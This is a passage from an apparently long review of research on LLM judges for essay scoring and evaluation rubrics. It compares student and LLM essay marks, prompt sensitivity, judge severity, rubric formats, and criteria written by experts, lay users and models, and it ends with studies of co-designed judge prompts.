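| Criterion | Maximum | Students | LLMs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
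| Register suited to the genre | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Paragraph structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | 10 | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | 5 | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Creative wording | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| The other eight criteria | 40 | 26.05 | 34.52 | +8.47 |
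| Total | 100 | 53.44 | 71.79 | +18.35 |

Spelling and register together account for 44.7% of the gap. An essay earns all ten spelling points if fewer than 1% of its words contain an error, five points up to 3%, and none above 3%, so a student who misspelt one word in thirty got the same zero as one who misspelt one in five. Every reader gave every LLM essay full marks for spelling.

Whether spelling should count depends on what the test is meant to measure, and other test designers have chosen to exclude it. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the marking guidance for an American task in which eighth-graders had 45 minutes to write a persuasive essay. Under that guidance, markers ignore errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar, because a pupil with time to revise could have corrected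 them.

The Korean readers adapted their rubric from a national framework that gives expression 10 of 45 points, and they raised its share to half. Park and Han's checks suggest that this weighting did not cause the LLMs' lead. When they gave all 16 criteria equal weight, the gap grew to about 21 points, and when they gave content, organisation and expression a third each, it grew to about 23. The readers had also added 20 points for creativity, which helped the students. Only an extreme choice of weights would have reversed the lead in this sample. On the published averages, the students would draw level only if the two creativity criteria and natural phrasing made up about 61% of the marks, instead of 25%. Dropping spelling and register altogether would still leave the LLM essays about ten points ahead.

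The readers agreed well on the totals and badly on the qualities where students did best. Park and Han measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when readers give identical marks and near 0 when the marks depend more on the reader than on the essay. For the average of the three readers, it was 0.82 for the total, 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. One reader found every model's phrasing more natural than the students', giving each model an average of at least 3.33 and the students 2.50. Another gave the students 4.17 and no model more than 0.83. Criteria based on things people can count, such as spelling errors, are easier to apply consistently, so a prompt author who wants a reliable rubric has a reason to favour them, but LLM text also does well on them.

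There were only six student essays, two at each school level, and the gap shrank from 24.75 points at elementary level to 8.63 at high school. The readers' suspicions may also have affected the marks. They had helped build the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from LLMs, and they guessed the source of each new essay while marking it. The decomposition is arithmetically sound, but it describes only one rubric as applied by three readers.

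### Three kinds of instruction at three universities

The Korean study does not show how much a prompt author can affect the marks by changing the instructions around the criteria. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tested this on 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three UK universities, about 50 from each. They varied three parts of the prompt, using three versions of each.

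| Part of the prompt | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None | A short description of each grade band | The full rubric for the assignment |
| Calibration | None | How often essays get each grade, e.g. about 25% get a First | The same, plus a warning that LLMs bunch marks towards the middle |
| Scoring strategy | Give a mark directly | Assess substance, evidence and clarity separately, then give one mark | Choose a grade band, weigh the evidence for and against it, then give a mark |

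Combining these gives 27 prompts. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked every essay under every prompt, for a total of 81 conditions. Corsi and colleagues calculated the root-mean-square error against the human marks for each condition, then how much of the variation in error each part of the prompt explained.

Which part of the prompt mattered most depended on the model. The criteria explained 57% of the variation for Gemini, and the scoring strategy explained 35% for GPT. For Claude, the strategy explained 32% and calibration 24%. The other five effects were not significant. With only 27 prompts per model, the estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for GPT's 35% runs from 8% to 60%. No interaction between two parts of the prompt was significant either, but the test had so little power that it could easily have missed one.

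These percentages are shares of the differences between prompts, which were larger for some models than for others. The prompt explained 2.0% of the variation in individual marks for Gemini, 1.2% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT, so GPT's 35%, though a large share, represents little variation in the marks.

No prompt was best at all three universities. At one, the lowest error came from Gemini with the full rubric, the grade distribution with the warning, and direct marking. At another, it came from Gemini with the same calibration and strategy but no rubric. At the third, it came from GPT with the full rubric, no calibration and the band-first strategy, while Gemini with the full rubric produced the worst result. Corsi and colleagues conclude that an institution has to test prompts on its own essays instead of adopting one that worked elsewhere.

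Corsi and colleagues also report that the best and worst conditions at each university differed by 3.8 to 5.1 marks of error. This overstates what a prompt author controls, because the best and worst conditions used different models in all three cases. They also acknowledge that they chose the best conditions using the same essays on which they measured the error. Giving every essay its university's average mark, a very crude method, produced errors of 6.95, 11.44 and 7.02 marks, and the best of 81 conditions improved on these by only 1.1, 1.7 and 0.6 marks. With about 50 essays per university, some of that improvement could be luck.

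Root-mean-square error also combines uniform harshness with changes in ranking, so the study can't show whether its instructions changed the criteria the models applied or only made them mark more harshly.

### How much harshness belongs to the model

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) separates the two. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve models, all given the same prompt, each marked 977 Portuguese practice essays three times. The essays were for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies.

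Severity is how far a marker's average lies below a reference, here the marks given by human correctors. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient, averaging 30 points above the human marks on the 1,000-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, at 189 points below. That 219-point gap is more than a full grade step on each competency. Yet the models' correlations with the human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores any constant difference between markers, so an evaluator who used it to choose a judge would learn nothing about the judge's severity. On four sets of American essays, the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while those of two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

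Sunkavalli also had 11 of the models mark some essays under a paraphrased rubric. The order of the models from lenient to harsh stayed nearly the same under the Portuguese paraphrase (Kendall correlation 0.89) but changed considerably under the English one (0.56). This means that about 3 of the 55 pairs of models swapped places in Portuguese and about 12 in English. The English result fell below the study's threshold of 0.8, and Sunkavalli treats it as a sign of fragility. However, the English rewording may not have moved the marks far. On the first set of American essays, seven of the models were within about three percentage points of one another in severity, so small shifts would have been enough to reorder them. The overall spread on that set remained large, at 26% of the scale under the paraphrase and 33% under the original.

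Restructuring the rubric had a larger effect on severity. When 11 models gave 125 of the Brazilian essays one overall mark instead of five competency marks, the shift in severity ranged across models from 0.79 standard deviations (roughly 140 points) in one direction to 0.41 in the other. Upgrading a model can shift severity about as much with the same prompt, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5.

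### The same rubric in different formats

An author who has settled on the criteria still has to decide how to present them. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five methods using five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran four of the methods on each of two sets marked by experts: 235 essays by American school students and 48 answers to specialist biology questions. The table shows the average error across the five models as a fraction of the mark scale, with the lowest and highest errors for individual models in brackets.

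| Method | What the judge works from | Essays | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | The experts' rubric, in one call | 0.129 (0.119–0.136) | 0.168 (0.120–0.263) |
| Metaprompting | A more detailed rubric that a model wrote from the original | 0.135 (0.125–0.152) | 0.182 (0.129–0.258) |
| Criteria decomposition | Sub-criteria that a model derived, with fitted weights | 0.156 (0.136–0.180) | not run |
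| List of items | One yes/no item per call, added up | not run | 0.146 (0.136–0.155) |
| Prompt optimisation | Instructions that software tuned on synthetic answers | 0.258 (0.137–0.333) | 0.215 (0.122–0.283) |

Giving the model the experts' rubric unchanged worked best on the essays, though metaprompting came close enough that the difference could be chance. The two worst methods, criteria decomposition and prompt optimisation, changed more than how the rubric was presented. Criteria decomposition replaced the experts' wording with sub-criteria written by a model and fitted their weights to synthetic essays, so the model's choices replaced some of the experts'. Prompt optimisation also relied on synthetic answers, and Dev and colleagues suspect that it learned the peculiarities of those answers. It nearly tripled GPT-4o's error on the essays, from 0.119 to 0.333.

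On the biology answers, marking one item at a time had the lowest average error, mainly because it helped the weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Both of the smaller GPT models also improved slightly, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the whole rubric. With 48 answers, only the change for Haiku is large enough to take seriously. It is plausible that a weak model loses track of a list that can run to 22 items while a stronger one does not. If so, the advantage of marking one item at a time should shrink as models improve.

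Huynh and colleagues tested related edits with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on three sets of American school essays. Human markers had scored the essays on 13 scales in all, for criteria such as organisation and word choice. The models marked all the criteria in one call, each in a separate call, or each in a separate call with three marked example essays and extra context about the task. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with the human marks by Kendall correlation.

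Adding examples and context gave GPT-4o its highest agreement on all 13 scales. The gain was largest on the persuasive essays, where agreement on word choice rose from 0.45 with separate calls alone to 0.55. For Llama, the same additions significantly improved agreement on two scales and reduced it on three. Separate calls improved Llama's agreement on 11 scales, while for GPT-4o they improved it on six and reduced it on four.

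The additions were made together, so the study cannot show whether the examples or the context made the difference. Some of the context came from guidance for a different group of markers, who had given each essay one overall mark. It included the remark that a student could have corrected errors and omissions with more time. This remark appeared in the edited prompt even when the model was marking spelling and grammar, where it might suggest leniency towards the errors being assessed. GPT-4o's agreement on that scale still rose from 0.36 to 0.47.

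Huynh and colleagues also tried the formats on 250 chatbot replies, with yes/no questions about whether each reply had followed its instructions. When GPT-4o answered all the questions in one call, its agreement with human experts was 0.17, compared with 0.46 when it answered them in separate calls. In the single call, the models' answers leaned heavily towards "yes".

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) asked two experienced writing tutors to mark 96 short essays, which GPT-4.1 also marked with and without a rubric. Agreement with the tutors on the total was 0.88 with the rubric and 0.76 without, on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large misses more than small ones. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the version "without" a rubric still told the model to apply the ESL Composition Profile, a published scheme for marking learners' English, and named the four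 qualities to assess. It lacked the description of each score level and a separate call for each quality. The tutors used the same rubric as the model, so the higher agreement shows that spelling out the levels helped GPT-4.1 to apply their standard, but not that the standard was a good one.

### A harsher mark or a different measure

Adding a constant to every mark can undo a change that affects only severity. Sunkavalli compared each model's marks with human marks on 100 essays, corrected for the average difference, and tested the correction on other essays. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160. Ten essays were enough to bring it down to 167, so severity was easy to correct, but it accounted for only about a sixth of the error.

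The rest came from disagreements about particular essays. In Sunkavalli's data, differences in the models' average severity accounted for 16.7% of the variation in marks, and differences in how they ranked individual essays accounted for 14.3%. Relative to human markers, the models were also harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four American sets, and harsher on weak essays than on strong ones in another. Correcting the average would leave such errors in place. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

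By this standard, changing the criteria, their weights or the thresholds between levels changes what is measured. Adding a constant to the Korean marks, for example, could not remove the rubric's reward for correct spelling. The examples and context in Huynh and colleagues' prompts also changed more than severity, because they affected how closely the ranking of the essays matched the human ranking. They might have changed the construct being measured, or only made the measurement of the same construct more accurate. Asking for one overall mark rather than several certainly changes severity and may also change the ranking.

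Among the instructions tested, telling the model how many essays usually get a First comes closest to concerning severity alone, because it describes the scale without adding a new merit to look for. However, Corsi and colleagues did not report whether it changed the essays' ranking. A prompt author can check this for any instruction by having the model mark the same essays with and without it, then comparing the average marks and the rankings.

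## Criteria written by experts, lay users and language models

The essay studies mainly varied how evaluators presented or applied an existing rubric, but another author might have chosen different criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) examined this by giving experts, lay users and LLMs the same tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching. The experts were five registered dietitians and five maths teachers. The lay users were five people who had received professional dietary advice and five who had been helped by a tutor or teaching assistant. Five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote criteria in both fields.

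Each field had three scenarios. In nutrition, a chatbot had to advise on a breakfast cereal, on eating with Crohn's disease and on losing weight. In maths, it had to give a hint on a half-solved equation, respond to a pupil's mistake and explain quadratic equations. All three groups first wrote criteria after reading only the request, then revised or added to them after reading three chatbot replies. People spent about 25 minutes on each scenario, with an interviewer asking what the reply should include. The models received only a short prompt for each phase.

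### What each group asked for

These examples are slightly shortened.

| Task | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereal | Under 20% of the daily value for added sugar, at least 10% for fibre and for protein | Details every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assesses the added sugar and its potential impact |
| Losing weight | Names no specific diet, such as keto or intermittent fasting | Gives examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | Advises against harmful or unsustainable diets |
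| Hint on an equation | Offers alternative approaches, such as finding common denominators first | Goes through the steps from the start and shows where the pupil is | Guides the pupil without solving the whole problem |
| Quadratic equations | Includes the standard form, ax² + bx + c | Opens with a few sentences that ease the reader in | States the quadratic formula correctly |

The experts drew on knowledge that the request did not contain. Dietitians set thresholds for sugar and fibre, and wanted the chatbot to ask about a person's dietary history and preferences. Before seeing any replies, they wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about follow-up questions, while lay users and models wrote none. Szymanski and colleagues also found that experts thought more about long-term benefit, such as whether a person could keep up a change of diet. Lay users wanted answers that were easy to use,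 for example with plain language, affordable food and clear headings.

The models mostly turned the request into a checklist of procedures. Before seeing replies, they wrote an average of 7.8 criteria about mathematical concepts and procedures, while the teachers averaged 1.4. Many of the models' criteria were broad, and a broad criterion leaves decisions to the judge. For example, "Advises against harmful diets" works only if the judge can already identify harmful diets, whereas the dietitian's version names some.

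Experts also disagreed with one another. After reading the replies, one maths teacher wrote that an explanation should not describe the role of the discriminant, the part of the quadratic formula that shows how many real solutions there are. Another wanted its implications included. If an evaluator had consulted only one of them, the criterion would have depended on which one. With five people in each group, differences between groups are hard to separate from differences between individuals. The models date from 2024, and better prompts might have made their criteria less generic.

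### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for the way people's criteria change as they grade outputs. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on LLM outputs. The supplied task required GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe them.

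Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they had not expected. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them, for example, at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

An author who adds a criterion after seeing an unexpected error may have discovered something that mattered all along, but relaxing a criterion because the model often fails it makes the standard depend on the model under test. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria, because participants revised them in response to particular outputs and a new model would produce different ones.

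Grading can also reveal that a criterion was ambiguous. All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. One did not want the model to extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another only wanted it to drop the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and so suited only the second. The first participant worked out what the criterion should say only after grading several outputs.

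People's standards can drift even without a written list of criteria. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes calling both replies bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pairs of unchanged models. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters had become harsher without changing which model they preferred. Evaluators can measure this drift by having people re-rate an unchanged item, as *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) did with a control idea.

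### When a rubric copies the replies

Szymanski and colleagues also found drift, with the three groups' criteria becoming more alike after they had seen the replies. Before reading the replies, dietitians wrote no criteria about how understandable an answer was, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2, compared with lay users' 1.8. In the maths scenarios, teachers and models began to ask for visual formatting, which neither had mentioned before. The contrast between experts' factual criteria and lay users' practical ones therefore applies mainly to the criteria they wrote before they saw the replies.

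Some of this convergence is useful, since dietitians may not think about readability until they see an answer that patients would struggle with. But authors also wrote criteria that described whatever the replies happened to contain. One model added a criterion that replies should identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next logical step, because one reply had done so. A hint that suggested another valid step would fail this criterion. The rubrics that Goel and colleagues extracted from single studies had the same weakness.

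A rubric based on a few replies can also miss what those replies leave out. If none of them includes a question about the patient's medical history, an author working from them will not require one, and the judge will give full marks to the next reply that omits it. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a statistical model learns the peculiarities of its training data. People were better than the language models at noticing faults in the replies. When one reply recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion that excluded both, but the models did not flag the problem.

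Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any replies, and return later for a slower review if the budget allows. Lay users would contribute during usability testing, and models would check that the criteria cover everything in the request. Nobody has yet tested this workflow in practice. Some of Shankar and colleagues' participants would have preferred the reverse order, and one who had started by choosing criteria said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. An author can get the benefits of both orders by writing a list first, keeping a copy, and recording which reply prompted each later change. This record makes it easy to distinguish changes that reward a feature of one reply from changes that correct an error.

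### Whether different criteria lead to different scores

Szymanski and colleagues did not use the criteria to score anything, so their study cannot show whether a dietitian's list and a model's list would favour different replies. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared scores from expert and model criteria using HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The model Qwen3-14B wrote its own criteria and point values for 300 of the questions. A smaller model then used both lists to mark a human-written answer to each.

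Scores under the physicians' criteria and scores under the model's unaided criteria had a Spearman correlation of 0.43, which measures how similarly they ranked the answers. When Dhole and Agichtein gave the model the physicians' criteria for 20 similar questions as examples, the correlation rose to as much as 0.55. The answers averaged 0.37 under the physicians' criteria but −0.04 under the model's unaided criteria, on a scale where 1 means earning every available point with no deductions.

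The low scores may come partly from errors in applying the scoring format rather than from poor medical judgement. In a published example, someone in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. The model wrote five criteria with positive points and five with negative points. The negative points should apply to faults, but the model attached them to good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency of complications. A reply that met all ten criteria would gain 17 points and lose 17, for a total of zero. When given the physicians' examples to follow, the model made this mistake in only one of five negative criteria.

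The physicians' criteria for the same question are flawed too, because they award 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour to progress but deduct 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Dhole and Agichtein's comparison cannot penalise this conflict, because it treats the physicians' scores as correct. Dhole and Agichtein also do not report a correlation for two physicians writing criteria independently, which would make the figure of 0.55 easier to interpret.

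In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics against a separate standard, people's earlier choices of the better reply in 1,147 pairs. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing either reply. LLM judges then chose between the replies with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the annotators' rubric. The table shows how often each of five of the seven judges agreed with the original human choice. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

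| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven judges were more accurate with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves, by 22 to 28 percentage points. The criteria seem to account for most of this gap, because people also did badly with a model's rubric. On a sample of 100 pairs, two human annotators were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini.

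In one pair, a user asked how much they would save with "120000 for 30 year" but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the reply to point this out and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a reply that assumed a rate of 3%.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary material, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs likely to mislead a judge, such as those where the worse reply was longer or better formatted. They did not select pairs to mislead people using the human rubrics. Their annotators were practitioners and doctoral students in computing or related fields, so the results compare people with models rather than specialists with lay users.

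A second measure in the study favours the human rubrics by construction. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of generating rubrics and called a generated criterion a "hallucination" if it matched nothing on the human list. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria met this definition. Some were certainly irrelevant, but the definition would also cover any sensible criterion that the annotators had overlooked.

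### Criteria learned from people's choices

Model-written criteria can perform about as well as human ones on RubricBench if they are derived from examples of human preferences. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, started with about 36,600 pairs of replies in which people had marked one as better. A model read both replies in a pair and proposed criteria that would tell them apart. The system combined these into a bank of about 1,000 criteria and learned weights that ranked the preferred replies higher. It then found pairs it still ranked wrongly or only narrowly right, generated plausible but inferior replies to make the task harder, and derived more criteria from these cases. Given a new request, it selects six criteria before seeing any reply.

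The same judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged 82.8% of RubricBench pairs correctly with the learned criteria, compared with 83.1% with the human rubrics and 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself. Like the criteria that copied the replies in Szymanski and colleagues' study, the learned criteria came from looking at replies, but here the model could see which reply people had preferred and had to explain the difference. When Sun and colleagues asked it to describe a good response instead, accuracy fell to 73.5%. Giving the six selected criteria equal weight reduced accuracy even further, to 64.3%, so the success depended largely on learning how much each criterion should count.

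The two kinds of rubric were equally accurate overall but measured different things. They led to different verdicts on 307 of the 1,147 pairs, and each was right on about half of those. For a request to write a short email, the learned criteria correctly penalised unrequested additions, while the human rubric rewarded completeness. For a request to polish a personal statement, the human rubric correctly required a revised text, while the learned criteria favoured a bulleted list of suggestions. On safety questions, the human rubrics were more accurate, at 92.5% against 83.8%.

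The learned criteria still depend on human assumptions, now those of the people who compared the replies. The criteria may also have had an advantage on this test, since they were learned from one of the datasets used to build RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples with overlapping text, but the remaining ones could still reflect the same annotators' tastes.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human choices with an assumption that a strong model's replies are usually better than a weak model's. GPT-5.1 drafted five rubrics for each task, and the system kept the one that best separated GPT-5.1's replies from those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. It then added missing criteria and removed misleading ones. Tkachenko and colleagues used the revised rubrics to rank replies from eight other models. Across four benchmarks, these rankings had an average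 correlation of 0.43 with those from expert rubrics, up from 0.36 for the first drafts.

Tkachenko and colleagues also use expert rubrics as the standard, but they excluded one benchmark's chemistry rubrics because some criteria were vague and the demands for numerical precision were inconsistent. They found that HealthBench's human-written answers did not score highly under its expert rubrics, which fits the average of 0.37 in Dhole and Agichtein's study. Experts may ask for more when they write rubrics than they include when they write answers.

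## A chatbot team designs its judge with teaching experts

In expert co-design, subject experts write and revise a judge prompt with developers, who know how models respond to instructions. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes one team that worked this way. Szymanski, who also led the study of dietitians and maths teachers, joined the team at a private American university for 12 weeks in 2025, observed its work for about 71 hours, and interviewed developers and experts.

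The team was building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise the university's lecturers on teaching problems. The team's three developers were a project manager, a technical lead and a software engineer. A scholar at the university's teaching centre set the aims. The experts advised lecturers, researched teaching or taught classes. The developers wanted an LLM judge that could pick out poor replies and compare their chatbot with a standard GPT model.

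### From a developers' draft to three workshops

The developers wrote the first rubric using online guides to good teaching consultation. It covered the quality of the advice and the coherence of the conversation, but they found it too generic. The project manager guessed that a judge using these criteria would be "six out of 10", and that experts' help could raise it to "nine out of 10".

The team then held three workshops of 90 minutes, each with two paid experts. Each workshop had four steps:

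1. The developers explained the project and told the experts that a model would apply the criteria.
2. The experts read the draft, discussed it and edited it in a shared document.
3. The developers showed them chatbot replies with the judge's scores and asked whether the criteria captured what mattered.
4. The experts used the chatbot themselves to see whether the revised criteria suited its replies.

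In the second step, the experts made the criteria more descriptive, especially the questions used to guide the judge. In the third, they disagreed with some of the judge's scores, so they clarified wording, adjusted the scales and added context. Szymanski and colleagues say the edits stayed minor because the experts couldn't rerun the judge during the workshop to see whether an edit had corrected a score. Using the chatbot led to no major changes either.

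The format may also have discouraged larger changes. One expert struggled to remember that the model was evaluating the chatbot while the experts were evaluating the criteria. Another wanted to see the criteria beforehand, for time to connect them with work experience. The experts started from a finished list, so they had to notice what was missing as well as improve the existing criteria. The small number of changes is therefore weak evidence that the developers' draft was nearly right.

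### When developers stood in for the experts

After the workshops, the team asked experts to rate chatbot replies so that it could compare their ratings with the judge's. The experts had to read each conversation, decide which criteria applied, and justify their rating. This was so tedious that the developers took over the rating, believing they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. The team then tried different judge prompts until the judge's rankings came closer to the experts' and developers' assessments.

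This step could bring back the developers' assumptions. Suppose an expert would mark down a reply that offers a solution before asking about the class, while a developer would find it helpfully direct. If the team uses the developer's rating as the target, tuning moves the judge towards the developer's view, even though the rubric keeps the experts' wording. The judge then agrees more with the developer's ratings, and the team may conclude that it has learned the experts' standard. Comparing developers' and experts' ratings of the same replies would reveal the problem, but Szymanski and colleagues report no such figures.

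The technical lead also reasoned that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, it might not be important, and the team could try one that separated the models better. That makes sense for finding differences between two chatbots, but a criterion that both satisfy can still be essential. One of the experts stressed protecting the confidentiality of lecturers who seek help. If both chatbots did this perfectly, a confidentiality criterion would look useless, but the team would still need it to detect an update that made a chatbot less confidential.

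Repeated tuning also risks overfitting. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), course staff compared GPT-4o's marks with their own and revised the rubric where the two differed systematically. They found that one round was usually enough and warned that more would overfit the rubric to GPT-4o and to the answers they had marked. The chatbot team also used patterns in the judge's scores to guide the chatbot's training. The chatbot could therefore learn any mistaken preference in the judge, and the same judge would then score it highly for that. The team could check the judge independently against expert-rated replies that nobody had used for tuning.

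### A jointly written prompt for science lessons

In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that education and computing researchers wrote together. They used it to instruct three models to act as a schoolteacher and assess 12 science curriculum units with EQuIP, a nine-item rubric based on American science standards. For each item, the model gave a score from 0 to 3, its evidence and reasoning, and a suggestion for improvement. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each part.

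| Model | Average score | Agreed with score | Agreed with reasoning | Agreed with suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% | 81.3% |

The high agreement on scores is weak evidence that Gemini or GPT-4o can tell good material from bad. He, Li and colleagues chose units from respected programmes, so the top score of 3 was usually a safe answer. Given Gemini's average, at least 95% of its scores were 3. A program that gave every unit a 3 would have come within about five percentage points of Gemini's agreement rate. The experts also saw each score before deciding whether they agreed, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

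Joint authorship did not prevent mistakes in the prompt, which lists only eight of the nine criteria. It leaves out how well a lesson integrates the three dimensions of the standards, though the models had the full criteria as an attachment and the published example includes a score for the missing one. The researchers also say that the prompt makes models reason before scoring, but it asks for the score before the evidence.

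The experts agreed only modestly with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.29 for physical science, 0.47 for life science and 0.49 for Earth science. In one lesson, eight- and nine-year-olds build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert scored the lesson 3 because the children predict, test and revise their ideas. The other scored it 1 because nothing prompts the children to use concepts such as force, so the lesson could become an arts-and-crafts exercise. The experts disagreed about what counts as learning science, and clearer wording alone would not resolve that.

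The study cannot show whether writing the prompt jointly improved the judgements, because it includes no comparison prompt written by education researchers alone or computing researchers alone. Either group might have produced the same results on its own.

### The nearest controlled tests

No published experiment seems to have compared how well a co-designed judge prompt and one that developers wrote alone match human ratings that neither group had seen. The closest test comes from text annotation, where researchers label passages using a codebook. A codebook defines each label and gives rules for applying it, so it does much the same job as a rubric.

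He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with two education experts who were classifying maths tutors' remarks to pupils as one of 29 kinds of tutoring move or "none". Six models applied an early version of the experts' codebook to 6,595 remarks, which showed where the models disagreed most. GPT-5.6 Sol then revised the codebook, either alone or with one of three kinds of expert help. The researchers tested each version on 4,032 other remarks that the experts had labelled.

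| Who revised the codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the early version) | none | 53.4% |
| The model alone | none | 53.1% |
| The model, with experts editing its proposals | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| The model, using experts' answers to its questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| The model, using disputed cases that experts had labelled and explained | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
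| The experts alone, over six months | about 300 hours, including annotation | 57.8% |

How the experts contributed mattered a great deal. Editing the model's proposals, the method most like the chatbot team's workshops, barely helped. When the experts labelled disputed cases and explained their choices, accuracy rose by 11.5 points over the early version. The model working alone had also been shown disputed cases, but it had to predict which side the experts would take. The gains were largest for the labels on which the models disagreed most.

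This supports combining expert decisions with a model's ability to write instructions, but it doesn't show that co-design beats developers working alone. Experts had written the early codebook, so every version contained their work. The same two experts supplied the help and the test labels. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that scoring against human labels treats them as the target, even when they reflect conventions missing from the written rules. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning these two experts' habits. They also completed the three tasks in the same order, with labelling last, and had already spent six months with the material. An expert new to the project might need far more than three hours.

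Related studies have similar gaps. In *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025), a model revised six marking rubrics using an expert's answers to its questions. Accuracy was two to four points higher than with the best fully automatic method, but each rubric had only about 46 test answers, so two points is roughly one answer. An LLM also answered some of the questions in the expert's place, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the expert. In *CoTAL* (Cohn, Ashwin and colleagues, 2025), teachers and researchers refined marking prompts, with reported gains of up to 38.9%. The baseline lacked worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and repeated revision, any of which could explain the gain without the teachers.

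Other studies test what experts contribute to a prompt, but not collaboration with them. *DEER* (2025) found that a judge's scores for 45 research reports correlated best with specialists' ratings when its prompt included guidance from experts on each task. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), every model was less accurate with a prompt it had written than with an expert's. The difference was sometimes small, as when GPT-5.5's accuracy on one group of chemical measurements fell from 99.2% to 98.1%.

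An expert may not need to write the rubric. *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science* (2024) found no significant difference between GPT-4's grades and the instructor's, whether the instructor or a model had written the rubric. In both cases, the prompt also included an example answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used rubrics to train models and found that model-written rubrics worked about as well as human ones if the model writing them had a reference answer, but worse if it didn't. A good answer from an expert may therefore contain much of what the expert would have put in a rubric.

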